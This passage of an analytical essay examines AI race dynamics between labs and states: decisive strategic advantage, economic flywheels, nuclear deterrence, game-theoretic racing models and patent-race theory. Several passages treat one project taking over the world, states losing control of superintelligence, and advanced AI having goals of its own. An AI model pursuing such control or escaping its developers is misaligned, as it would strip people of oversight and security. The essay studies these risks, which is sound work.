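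Chinese developers have become major suppliers of open-weight models, so these estimates also roughly indicate how far China's published models trail. They exclude models that companies on either side keep private. For a race between two countries, Gan uses a lead of four to eight months, again from the AI Futures Project.

A shorter lag may not mean a smaller gap in capability if progress has sped up. The similar rates of improvement that the *Blueprint* describes would fit either an exponential with a steady lag or an accelerating curve still far from its blow-up date, so the evidence so far cannot rule out later divergence.

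### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

A lead might be decisive even in a gradual takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's view that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. On that assumption, he put the chance that one AI project could still take over the world at more than 30 percent.

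Kokotajlo started from military history, judging that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times as fast.

Critics objected that to get far ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project can publish its innovations or hoard them. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones, so to be ahead, the leader only needs a larger private stock than any single rival. Because it has more innovations to use, it also adds to that stock faster, and its lead grows.

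The argument assumes that a project can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during takeoff, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought that investors or governments could fund a secretive project for several years, so it would not have to sell its discoveries.

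In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong because he had measured leads in hoarded ideas at one point and in clock time at another. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

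His analogy is two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The cars represent two rivals on the same curve who share nothing. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

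In that case, the ratio of capabilities also shrinks. If both projects can use 900 public ideas and the leader has 100 private ones, the leader's advantage is 11 percent. If the public ideas then grow to 9,000 and the leader's private ideas double to 200, its advantage falls to about 2 percent. In Kokotajlo's revised view, the more widely AI progress is distributed, the harder it is for one project to become dominant.

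Kokotajlo still defends two of the original steps. He thinks that the lead needed for dominance shortens as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He doubts that a project relying mainly on public research could keep such a lead through a takeoff. But he thinks that doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. He also reports that Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a smaller body such as a company might.

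One reader of the review asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in clock time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If power depends on the capability ratio, a project that makes most of its own progress on an accelerating curve gains more from a constant lead in months, and the original conclusion is right for that project. If clock time is what matters, the project can at most preserve its lead.

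### When money keeps the gap open

Kokotajlo and Gan both focus on capability, but a follower that catches up in the laboratory may still fall behind in the economy. The economist Tobias Sytsma studied this possibility for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). Sytsma defines such an advantage as a regime in which feedback within the economy widens an early lead until the follower's feasible policies can no longer restore the balance in any relevant period, unless a large outside shock intervenes.

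His model has two blocs that differ in how good their AI is (the technology gap), how widely they use it (the deployment gap), and how much infrastructure they have to run it (the hardware gap). Better technology makes wider use possible, and use generates experience that improves the technology. Better technology and wider use both raise income, which pays for more hardware, which allows even wider use.

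In the simplest case chips are plentiful, investment adjusts quickly and the leader's initial head start has run out. Two equations then decide the outcome:

change in technology gap = p × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + q × deployment gap

The rates p and q are negative if each gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower imitates the leader. β is how much the leader learns from deployment, and ρ is how much deployment increases when technology improves. An early lead dies out only if p + q is negative and p × q is larger than β × ρ.

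If p and q are both −0.2 a year and β and ρ are 0.1, two equal gaps halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are 0.3 instead, the gaps double about every seven years, because each widens the other, even though each would close on its own. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so a doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. He calls this loop the development flywheel, and it does not require AI to improve itself. If p is positive, as when AI speeds up AI research enough, the technology gap grows on its own, and the lead grows no matter what the follower learns from deployment.

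Scarce hardware can slow the leader's deployment, but in the model it can also become a barrier to the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on more chips. If the technology and hardware gaps each tend to close by 20 percent a year, and each unit of income gap adds 0.1 a year to the hardware gap, the lead grows when β is above 0.2. If the leader reinvests half as strongly, β has to be above 0.6. Slow investment delays the income gap, but the lead still grows if technology and deployment already reinforce each other strongly enough.

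Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months for the leader. The lead disappeared in about a fifth of the runs, regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, between 39 and 62 percent of runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 percent of those runs, p was positive.

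These percentages are weak evidence of how likely dominance is in the real world. Sytsma drew p evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five eighths of the draws were positive, and a positive p is enough to make the lead grow. He derived the upper limit from estimates that automated research would speed up software progress three to six times, then assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after the follower copied the leader's advances. That quarter is a guess, and much of the result depends on it. The more informative finding is that 82 runs reached the 100-fold gap without a positive p, almost all of them through reinvestment in hardware.

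The report's opening describes falling behind as essentially permanent once the feedback takes hold, but its conclusion says that regimes can shift and that rivals can, in principle, contest an advantage. Sytsma tested this by letting the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of a policy that restricts the leader's chips and slows its expansion prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of runs where p was negative, but in only 12 percent of runs where it was positive. Intervening earlier worked better in both cases. Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with a positive p and 14.5 years without, though some runs took only three years.

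Sytsma does not claim to forecast when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and he leaves open whether economic dominance would become military or political dominance. The model has no third countries or alliances. It also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and assumes that its operators can control it. The model holds its rates constant, so a gap that starts growing grows forever. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster the further it fell behind, the gap would become very large but stay finite.

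## When does a small lead decide the whole race?

In a race model, the payoff from a lead depends largely on the assumed takeoff speed. Suppose two companies bid for one government contract, and each company's chance of winning is proportional to the capability of its systems. One company is six months ahead. If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as capable and it wins 59 percent of the time. If capability doubles every three months, the ratio is 4 and the leader wins 80 percent of the time. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64 and the leader wins more than 98 percent of the time, which makes the race almost winner-take-all.

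On an accelerating curve, the leader's chance of winning also depends on when the government makes the award. With a three-month lead and the strongest feedback considered earlier (k = 1), the leader would win 56 percent of the time if the award came a year before the blow-up date and 88 percent of the time if it came two weeks before. If both companies then hit the same ceiling and the government waited three more months, the odds would be even again.

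A small lead can decide the whole race only if nobody can win back the prize. A contract doesn't meet this condition, because the loser can bid for the next one.

### What would make an advantage decisive

*Against racing to AGI* treats a decisive strategic advantage as the finish line of an AI race, because ordinary economic competition has no point at which anyone has won. Bostrom defined this advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. Without it, the losers also have less to fear, since they may catch up or together be too strong for the winner to dominate.

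Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give a state a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. First, military capability would have to jump very quickly. If it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger coming and sabotage the leading project. Second, superintelligence would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

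The second condition is demanding. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for a standoff between two nuclear powers, in which a first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

(I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Here p is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If p is 0.5, striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 1,020. The threshold falls to about 122 if p is 0.9, and to about 20 if p is 0.99. A better chance of success may therefore not change the decision whether to strike until success is close to certain.

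The same paper argues that the AI race lacks this brake. Once the leader has an AGI that obeys it, the follower can't strike back, and if the leader loses control of its system, the follower is ruined too. But the first claim assumes that the follower's nuclear arsenal no longer works, which is the point in dispute.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would still work. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI will not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. An attacker could not test such a complex operation under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional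 military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Takeoff speed affects how long these countermeasures would work. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that strategic forces take very long to modify. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI sped up science appreciably, an adversary might find weaknesses faster than a state could rebuild its forces. The submarine's schedule does not refute Fearon, because his cheaper measures, such as decoys, do not need eleven years, but it shows that a state could replace little of its arsenal during a takeoff of a year or two.

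Some AI-enabled weapons would give a large advantage without being decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance, from lesser weapons such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The attacked country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Why the same assumptions make racing dangerous

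Katzke and Futerman assume, without defending the claim, that superintelligence would be decisive. They also assume that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a state that believes both assumptions should not want a race.

The first danger is war. If one state's project threatens to end another's independence, the second state has good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the leader would not need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely given the infrastructure required. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Preventing the rival from stealing the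 work would protect the lead but give the rival more reason to attack.

The next risk is loss of control, because a system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power can also defeat those of the state that built it. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the state keeps control, the few people who direct the system would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably destroy the liberal democracy that an American project was meant to protect.

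They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less trust the states need. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing while the rival holds back is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 1 in 9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one half.

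Their own example shows how the argument can fail. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build. The trust dilemma therefore depends on whether each state can lower the other's estimate of the chance that it will build.

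Another reply is that dominance does not require a sudden jump. Kokotajlo's case for dominance after a gradual takeoff and Sytsma's investment loops both describe a leader that slowly pulls away. Katzke and Futerman consider this path less likely because rivals would see the outcome well in advance and the gains would spread across borders. But if it is possible, the link between a decisive advantage and a dangerously fast takeoff is weaker than they claim. A state might also want superintelligence mainly for economic growth. Its rivals would then have less reason to go to war over it or to race.

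Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, sees the main danger in the period before AGI, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and may miscalculate. On this view, a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, also in that collection, disagrees because he thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners and the consequences grow with capability. Kreps's proposal also needs the race to be both fast and transparent, but a state that believes the winner will dominate has strong reasons for secrecy.

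If Fearon is right, winning the race brings no decisive advantage and gives rivals no reason to attack. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government may still attack if it wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to carry out a disarming strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) later proposed a strategy that does not depend on whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. It advises the United States to make itself more resilient to whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

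### From a lottery to winner-take-all

Companies mostly compete for something smaller than world domination, and a late arrival may still do well. Gan represents this with an adjustable number in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Several laboratories work towards the same milestone, and one of them will win a commercial prize. If a laboratory arrives at date T, its chance of winning is

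e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories)

Economists call this a logit contest, and κ is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against any one rival by e^κ. Only the differences between arrival dates affect the laboratories' chances.

The next table gives the chance that a laboratory wins when it is ahead of two rivals that are level with each other.

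| Contest sensitivity (per month) | One month ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 33% | 33% |
| **0.0375** | 34% | 44% |
| **0.075 (Gan's baseline)** | 35% | 55% |
| **0.15** | 37% | 75% |
| **1** | 58% | over 99.9% |
| **5** | 99% | over 99.9% |

At zero, chance alone decides who wins the prize. At 5, the race is practically winner-take-all, and a one-month lead is enough to win it. Gan's baseline corresponds to capability that doubles about every nine months in the contract example at the start, where the odds of winning were proportional to capability.

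### Gan's takeoff model

The contest is attached to a model of takeoff with three moving parts: compute, capability and safety knowledge. Compute doubles every six months. Capability is an index that starts at 0 with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends at 1 with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

pace of capability = research productivity × (research share × compute)^0.5

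A laboratory's research share is the part of its compute that it spends on making its models more capable. Productivity rises tenfold as the index goes from 0 to 1, to represent AI helping with AI research. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the first half of the index takes about 15 months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes all later development safer:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of capability) × e^(−safety knowledge)

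A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 percent. The hazard over a full-speed takeoff sums to 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the index, which takes up the last three months.

Each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it throughout. It spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and customers get the rest. If a catastrophe happens in any laboratory, all of them lose everything. Otherwise a laboratory expects

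e^(−rT) × (its own business value + the prize × its chance of winning)

where r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. In the baseline there are three laboratories, and the prize is three times as valuable as one laboratory's business. Counting each business as 1, the winner ends up with 4 and each loser with 1.

### How much danger a laboratory accepts to save a month

Slowing down gives a laboratory more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but it also lengthens the laboratory's exposure to hazard at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month the value of a month. When laboratories put half their compute into research, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6, for a net reduction of roughly 8.3 points.

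Suppose all three laboratories are level and one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent. It expected 1 + 3 × 0.333 = 2 before and now expects 2.05, a gain of 2.5 percent. Getting paid a month sooner adds 0.25 percent, so the total is 2.75 percent. The cost is extra hazard, but only one of three projects has sped up, so industry hazard rises by only a third of the value of a month. The laboratory therefore keeps accelerating as long as a month is worth less than 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. For N laboratories, this hurdle is

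N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, here one half.

If a common rule made all three laboratories arrive a month earlier, no one's chance of winning would change, and they would gain only 0.25 percent from earlier payment. The hazard, however, would rise by the full value of a month. Laboratories maximising their joint payoff would therefore keep slowing down until another month was worth only 0.25 percent, whereas racing laboratories would stop when another month was worth 33 times that much.

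| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Racing, prize is a lottery** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Racing, half the baseline sensitivity** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **Racing, baseline** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, twice the baseline sensitivity** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving the contest sensitivity lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, while doubling it raises the chance by only six. The increase is smaller partly because the laboratories reach the limit of 95 percent of compute for research, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety.

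A smaller prize has the same effect as a less sensitive contest. If the prize's share of the total value drops from a half to a quarter, the hurdle falls by the same amount as when κ is halved, and the chance of catastrophe is again 49 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the laboratories' speed whether they face a moderate prize that depends heavily on speed or a huge one that depends on it only a little.

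Turning the prize into a lottery removes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or about 91 percent. But each laboratory also ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. If Gan first makes laboratories count all of that danger and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

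The number of rivals also matters. Two laboratories would put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five would reach the 95 percent limit. If all laboratories published their findings immediately, none could get ahead and each one's research would move everyone's arrival date, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the competition.

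In Gan's model, extra safety work does less than one might hope. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, they would race harder, putting all of the remaining 75 percent into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers controls and audits but not speed, so in the model it does not change the racing hurdle.

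### The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs

The 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of disaster in the baseline row of Gan's table are assumptions, not findings about the effects of competition. Both figures, and the number of companies, come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers the two figures "for the sake of example" and calls its authors highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, and chooses κ to make that an equilibrium.

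The 69 months and the 6 percent are results that depend on how much safety research achieves, which Gan fits to another judgement from the same example. The AI Futures Project guessed that risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead uses the 40 percent for a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff. If safety research achieved nothing, laboratories in the model would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule, because delay would only prolong the exposure to risk.

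Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 percent, but the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough by themselves to push laboratories past a 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which would fall in this range, but Gan expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these overall estimates.

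The results are more robust to a slower takeoff than to a faster one. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and Gan refits κ so that laboratories still choose a 50 percent research share, the common rule takes 84 months and carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for racing. Removing the contest still closes most of the gap.

If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each month at a given level is riskier and moving faster avoids more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the exposure term grows from 2.6 to 6.4 points, while the benefit of extra knowledge stays about the same. A laboratory whose rivals spend 50 percent would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can.

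Despite this failure, the laboratories race harder as takeoff gets shorter when Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and lets them choose.

| Full-speed takeoff | Research share when racing | Actual length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 months** | 95% | 7 months | 77% |
| **12 months** | 95% | 9 months | 79% |
| **18 months** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **24 months** | 37% | 26 months | 70% |
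| **36 months** | 33% | 39 months | 66% |

Gan holds κ fixed because it describes how the market rewards a head start, which need not depend on the length of takeoff. But if customers reward capability rather than early arrival, the contract example applies, and a month's lead is worth less when progress is slower. A 36-month takeoff would then make the contest less sensitive to a lead, and laboratories would race less than in the last row.

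The model also leaves out much that could change the pace. Laboratories cannot react to one another during the takeoff, and their payoffs exclude both revenue from customers and the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else.

### When the state in front prefers to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model in which the harm can outweigh any prize. Two states, whose situation is described by five variables, each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause.

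The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. It depends partly on how quickly a win turns into military power, and this is where takeoff speed enters. C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1, and it can be greater than 1. The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Finally, σ is uncertainty about the technology. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

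P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of (1 − s) / σ, added to Δ/σ if it is the frontrunner and subtracted if it is the laggard. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner prefers to pause when

C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

and there is a similar but higher threshold for pausing when the laggard races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these values of C above which each state prefers to pause:

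| | Against a rival that pauses | Against a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| **Two level states (Δ = 0)** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Frontrunner (Δ = 0.2)** | always pauses | 1.4 |
| **Laggard (Δ = 0.2)** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If neither state has a lead and the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption". If the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, both racing and both pausing are equilibria, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

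A clear lead can make the frontrunner more cautious and the laggard more willing to race. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time if both states pause. Racing would raise that to 97 percent, but with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it won. The laggard has more to gain, since racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause.

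A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. For two evenly matched states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold, from 1.6 to 0.8. If W is below about 0.39, a state prefers to pause if its rival does too, even at C = 0, where a catastrophe leaves it with nothing but does no further harm. If it lost the race without a catastrophe, it would still have more than 0.6.

The "pause" in this model is weaker than the moratorium in the paper's argument. The two win probabilities always add up to 1, so even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. The payoff when both pause is therefore the payoff when both develop carefully. σ also does not allow for the chance that superintelligence is impossible, which Roussel and colleagues say it represents. It works like the inverse of Gan's κ. When σ is close to zero, even the smallest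 lead wins, and when σ is large, the race approaches a lottery. Their finding that uncertainty favours a pause is better read as another result about how sensitive the contest is to a lead.

Whether C is high enough in reality is a separate question. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes since 2023 as signs that people increasingly worry about losing control, although they accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Most of this evidence concerns experts and the public, but the thresholds depend on how governments weigh losing control against falling behind.

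In Gan's baseline, a loser keeps a quarter of what the winner gets and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing, which corresponds to W = 0.75 and C = 0 in the other model. The companies in his model treat a catastrophe as no worse than going out of business.

### What a smoother prize would change

When rivals are close, a payoff that rises smoothly with the lead gives them less reason to rush. If three laboratories are level, an extra month raises a laboratory's chance of winning by 24 percentage points in a nearly winner-take-all race (κ = 1), but by only 1.7 points in a smoother one (κ = 0.075). The comparison reverses if one laboratory is already a year ahead. At κ = 1 it has practically won, and another month adds almost nothing. At κ = 0.075 its chance of winning is 55 percent, and another month adds almost 2 points, so it still has some reason to rush.

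The commercial evidence mostly supports the smoother version. Open-weight models that trail the frontier by months already match it on several economically valuable tasks, and customers can switch when a better model appears. Katzke and Futerman also cite research on how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, which suggests that a state can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier.

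In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) cite the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 as a precedent. The monopoly brought the United States unparalleled influence but not world domination, and an arms race followed. But the United States did not try to use its monopoly to conquer the world, so the episode cannot show that a more determined state would have failed.

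The case for a winner-take-all prize depends on developments that have not happened yet, such as a self-sustaining acceleration or a way to disarm a nuclear power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists basic questions that advocates of a race still have to answer, including which weapons would be decisive and how intelligent an AI would have to be to provide them. It also raises the possibility of gaining a decisive advantage without violence, through persuasion and propaganda. If advanced AI has goals of its own, the state that wins the race might not hold the advantage.

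A prize can also grow slowly with the size of the lead over most of its range and then jump at one point. In the nuclear example, if domination were worth 100 to the attacker, a lead that raised the chance of a successful first strike from 50 to 90 percent would not make the strike worthwhile, but one that raised it from 90 to 99 percent would. Two rivals could compete for years over advantages that make little difference, then reach a point where a lead of a few months matters a great deal.

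## Do leaders pre-empt their rivals, and do followers drop out?

Long before anyone wins a race, a lead can make the follower give up, the leader slow down, or both rush to move first. Economists studied these reactions in the patent-race models of the 1980s.

### How a one-step lead can end a race

In the earliest patent-race models, a firm's chance of success on any day depended only on what it spent that day, so nobody could be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) introduced races with several stages, in which earlier progress counts. It showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can make its rivals give up. This is called "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

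A small example shows why this can happen. Two laboratories, A and B, compete for a prize of 60. Each month a laboratory can do nothing, complete one step for 10, or rush through two steps for 40. Each can see how many steps the other has left, and both prefer to win sooner. If they finish in the same month, they split the prize. We can work out what they will do by backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the end of the race.

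If both have one step left, both take it, and each earns 30 − 10 = 20. If A has one step left and B has two, A will finish this month. B can at best tie by rushing, which would earn it 30 − 40 = −10, so B quits and A earns 50. If A has two steps left and B has three, and A takes one step, B can catch up only by spending 40 to reach a position worth 20. B quits here too, and A finishes at an ordinary pace.

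The laboratories behave very differently if both have two steps left. A laboratory that takes one step loses the race if the other rushes, but if both rush, each loses 10. In equilibrium, each chooses at random, rushing with probability 2/3, taking one step with probability 2/9 and waiting with probability 1/9. All three choices earn 0 on average against such a rival.

| Steps left | What A does | What B does | A expects | B expects |
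|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 1, B: 1** | Takes one step | Takes one step | 20 | 20 |
| **A: 1, B: 2** | Takes one step | Quits | 50 | 0 |
| **A: 2, B: 2** | Usually rushes | Usually rushes | 0 | 0 |
| **A: 2, B: 3** | Takes one step a month | Quits | 40 | 0 |

Two level laboratories spend the whole 60 between them on average. With a one-step lead, A spends only 20, which is what it would spend if B did not exist. Harris and Vickers (1985) proved a more general version of this result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. The winner often behaves as if it were the only player, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. Which player wins depends on factors such as how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress.

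### What keeps the follower in

B quits because it can see A's position and cannot overtake A. If either condition fails, B may stay. Fudenberg and colleagues defined the leader as the firm with the shortest expected time left until discovery, and found that a small lead is decisive only if the other firm cannot leapfrog the leader. Suppose that in the last row of the table a laboratory can also pay 5 a month for a 20 percent chance of finishing the race at once. B then takes that chance each month until A finishes, and expects to gain about 8. A still advances one step at a time, but its expected profit falls from 40 to about 25.

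Secrecy can also keep B in the race. If B cannot see A's progress, it may suspect that A has abandoned the project. B would spend 30 to complete its three steps if A has quit, or 20 before discovering that A had won if it has not. B should continue if it thinks A is more than 40 percent likely to have quit. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyses races in which each firm's progress is secret and changes by chance, and derives a strategic reason why "big things happen fast".

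When progress depends partly on luck, a follower can catch up without any special leap. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race of this kind and found that the leader puts more effort into research than the follower, and that both increase their effort if the follower draws level. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a longer race, where effort rises as the gap narrows. Extra effort is most likely to change who wins when the race is close.

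Laboratory experiments support only part of this. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players on average made the greatest effort when they were tied. But *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002), which tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Real followers seem less likely to drop out than the theory predicts.

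### How the rush to be first uses up the prize

In the stage race, a leader with a clear advantage can relax. If neither firm has an advantage but either could gain one by moving early, the fear that the other will move first can make both hurry. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) describes this preemption game, in which two firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Waiting saves money, but the first to adopt has the market to itself for a while.

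*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) illustrates the game with figures from which the outcome can be calculated. Multiplied by 1,000, they describe a technology that costs 1,000 today and gets about 8 percent cheaper each year. Before either firm has it, neither earns anything. A firm that has it alone earns 30 a year, and once both have it, each earns 12. Both firms discount the future at 2 percent a year.

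If one firm could be sure of going first, it would adopt in year 15, when the cost has fallen to 300, and the other would follow in the middle of year 27. In today's money, the leader's plan would be worth 358 and the follower's 283. But the second firm would rather lead, so it would adopt just before year 15, and the first would then do better to adopt even earlier. The adoption date keeps getting earlier until leading is worth no more than following, which happens shortly after year 7, when the technology still costs 562. One firm adopts then and the other still waits until year 27, but each firm's plan is now worth 283.

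The rush depends on each firm being able to change its plans. Steg points out that it does not occur in an earlier model in which firms commit to adoption dates in advance. Firms that can change their plans don't always rush either. In Steg's second example, each firm already earns 6 a year from an older product, which becomes worthless if only the rival adopts, and a sole adopter earns 22 a year. If they rush, one firm adopts in year 13 and each ends up with 352. If both wait until year 35 and adopt together, each gets 419. A firm that adopted alone before then would get at most 410, so waiting is also an equilibrium. Companies with a profitable business to protect may therefore hold back if each expects the other to.

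### A danger that both sides share

Waiting also benefits an AI laboratory by giving safety research more time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) adds this benefit to a preemption game between two states. Its best-known conclusion is that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race.

The prize, V, is the economic value of AGI. It follows a random path with an upward or downward trend, as share prices do in standard finance models. The chance that a system deployed after τ years of safety research is safe is

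π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

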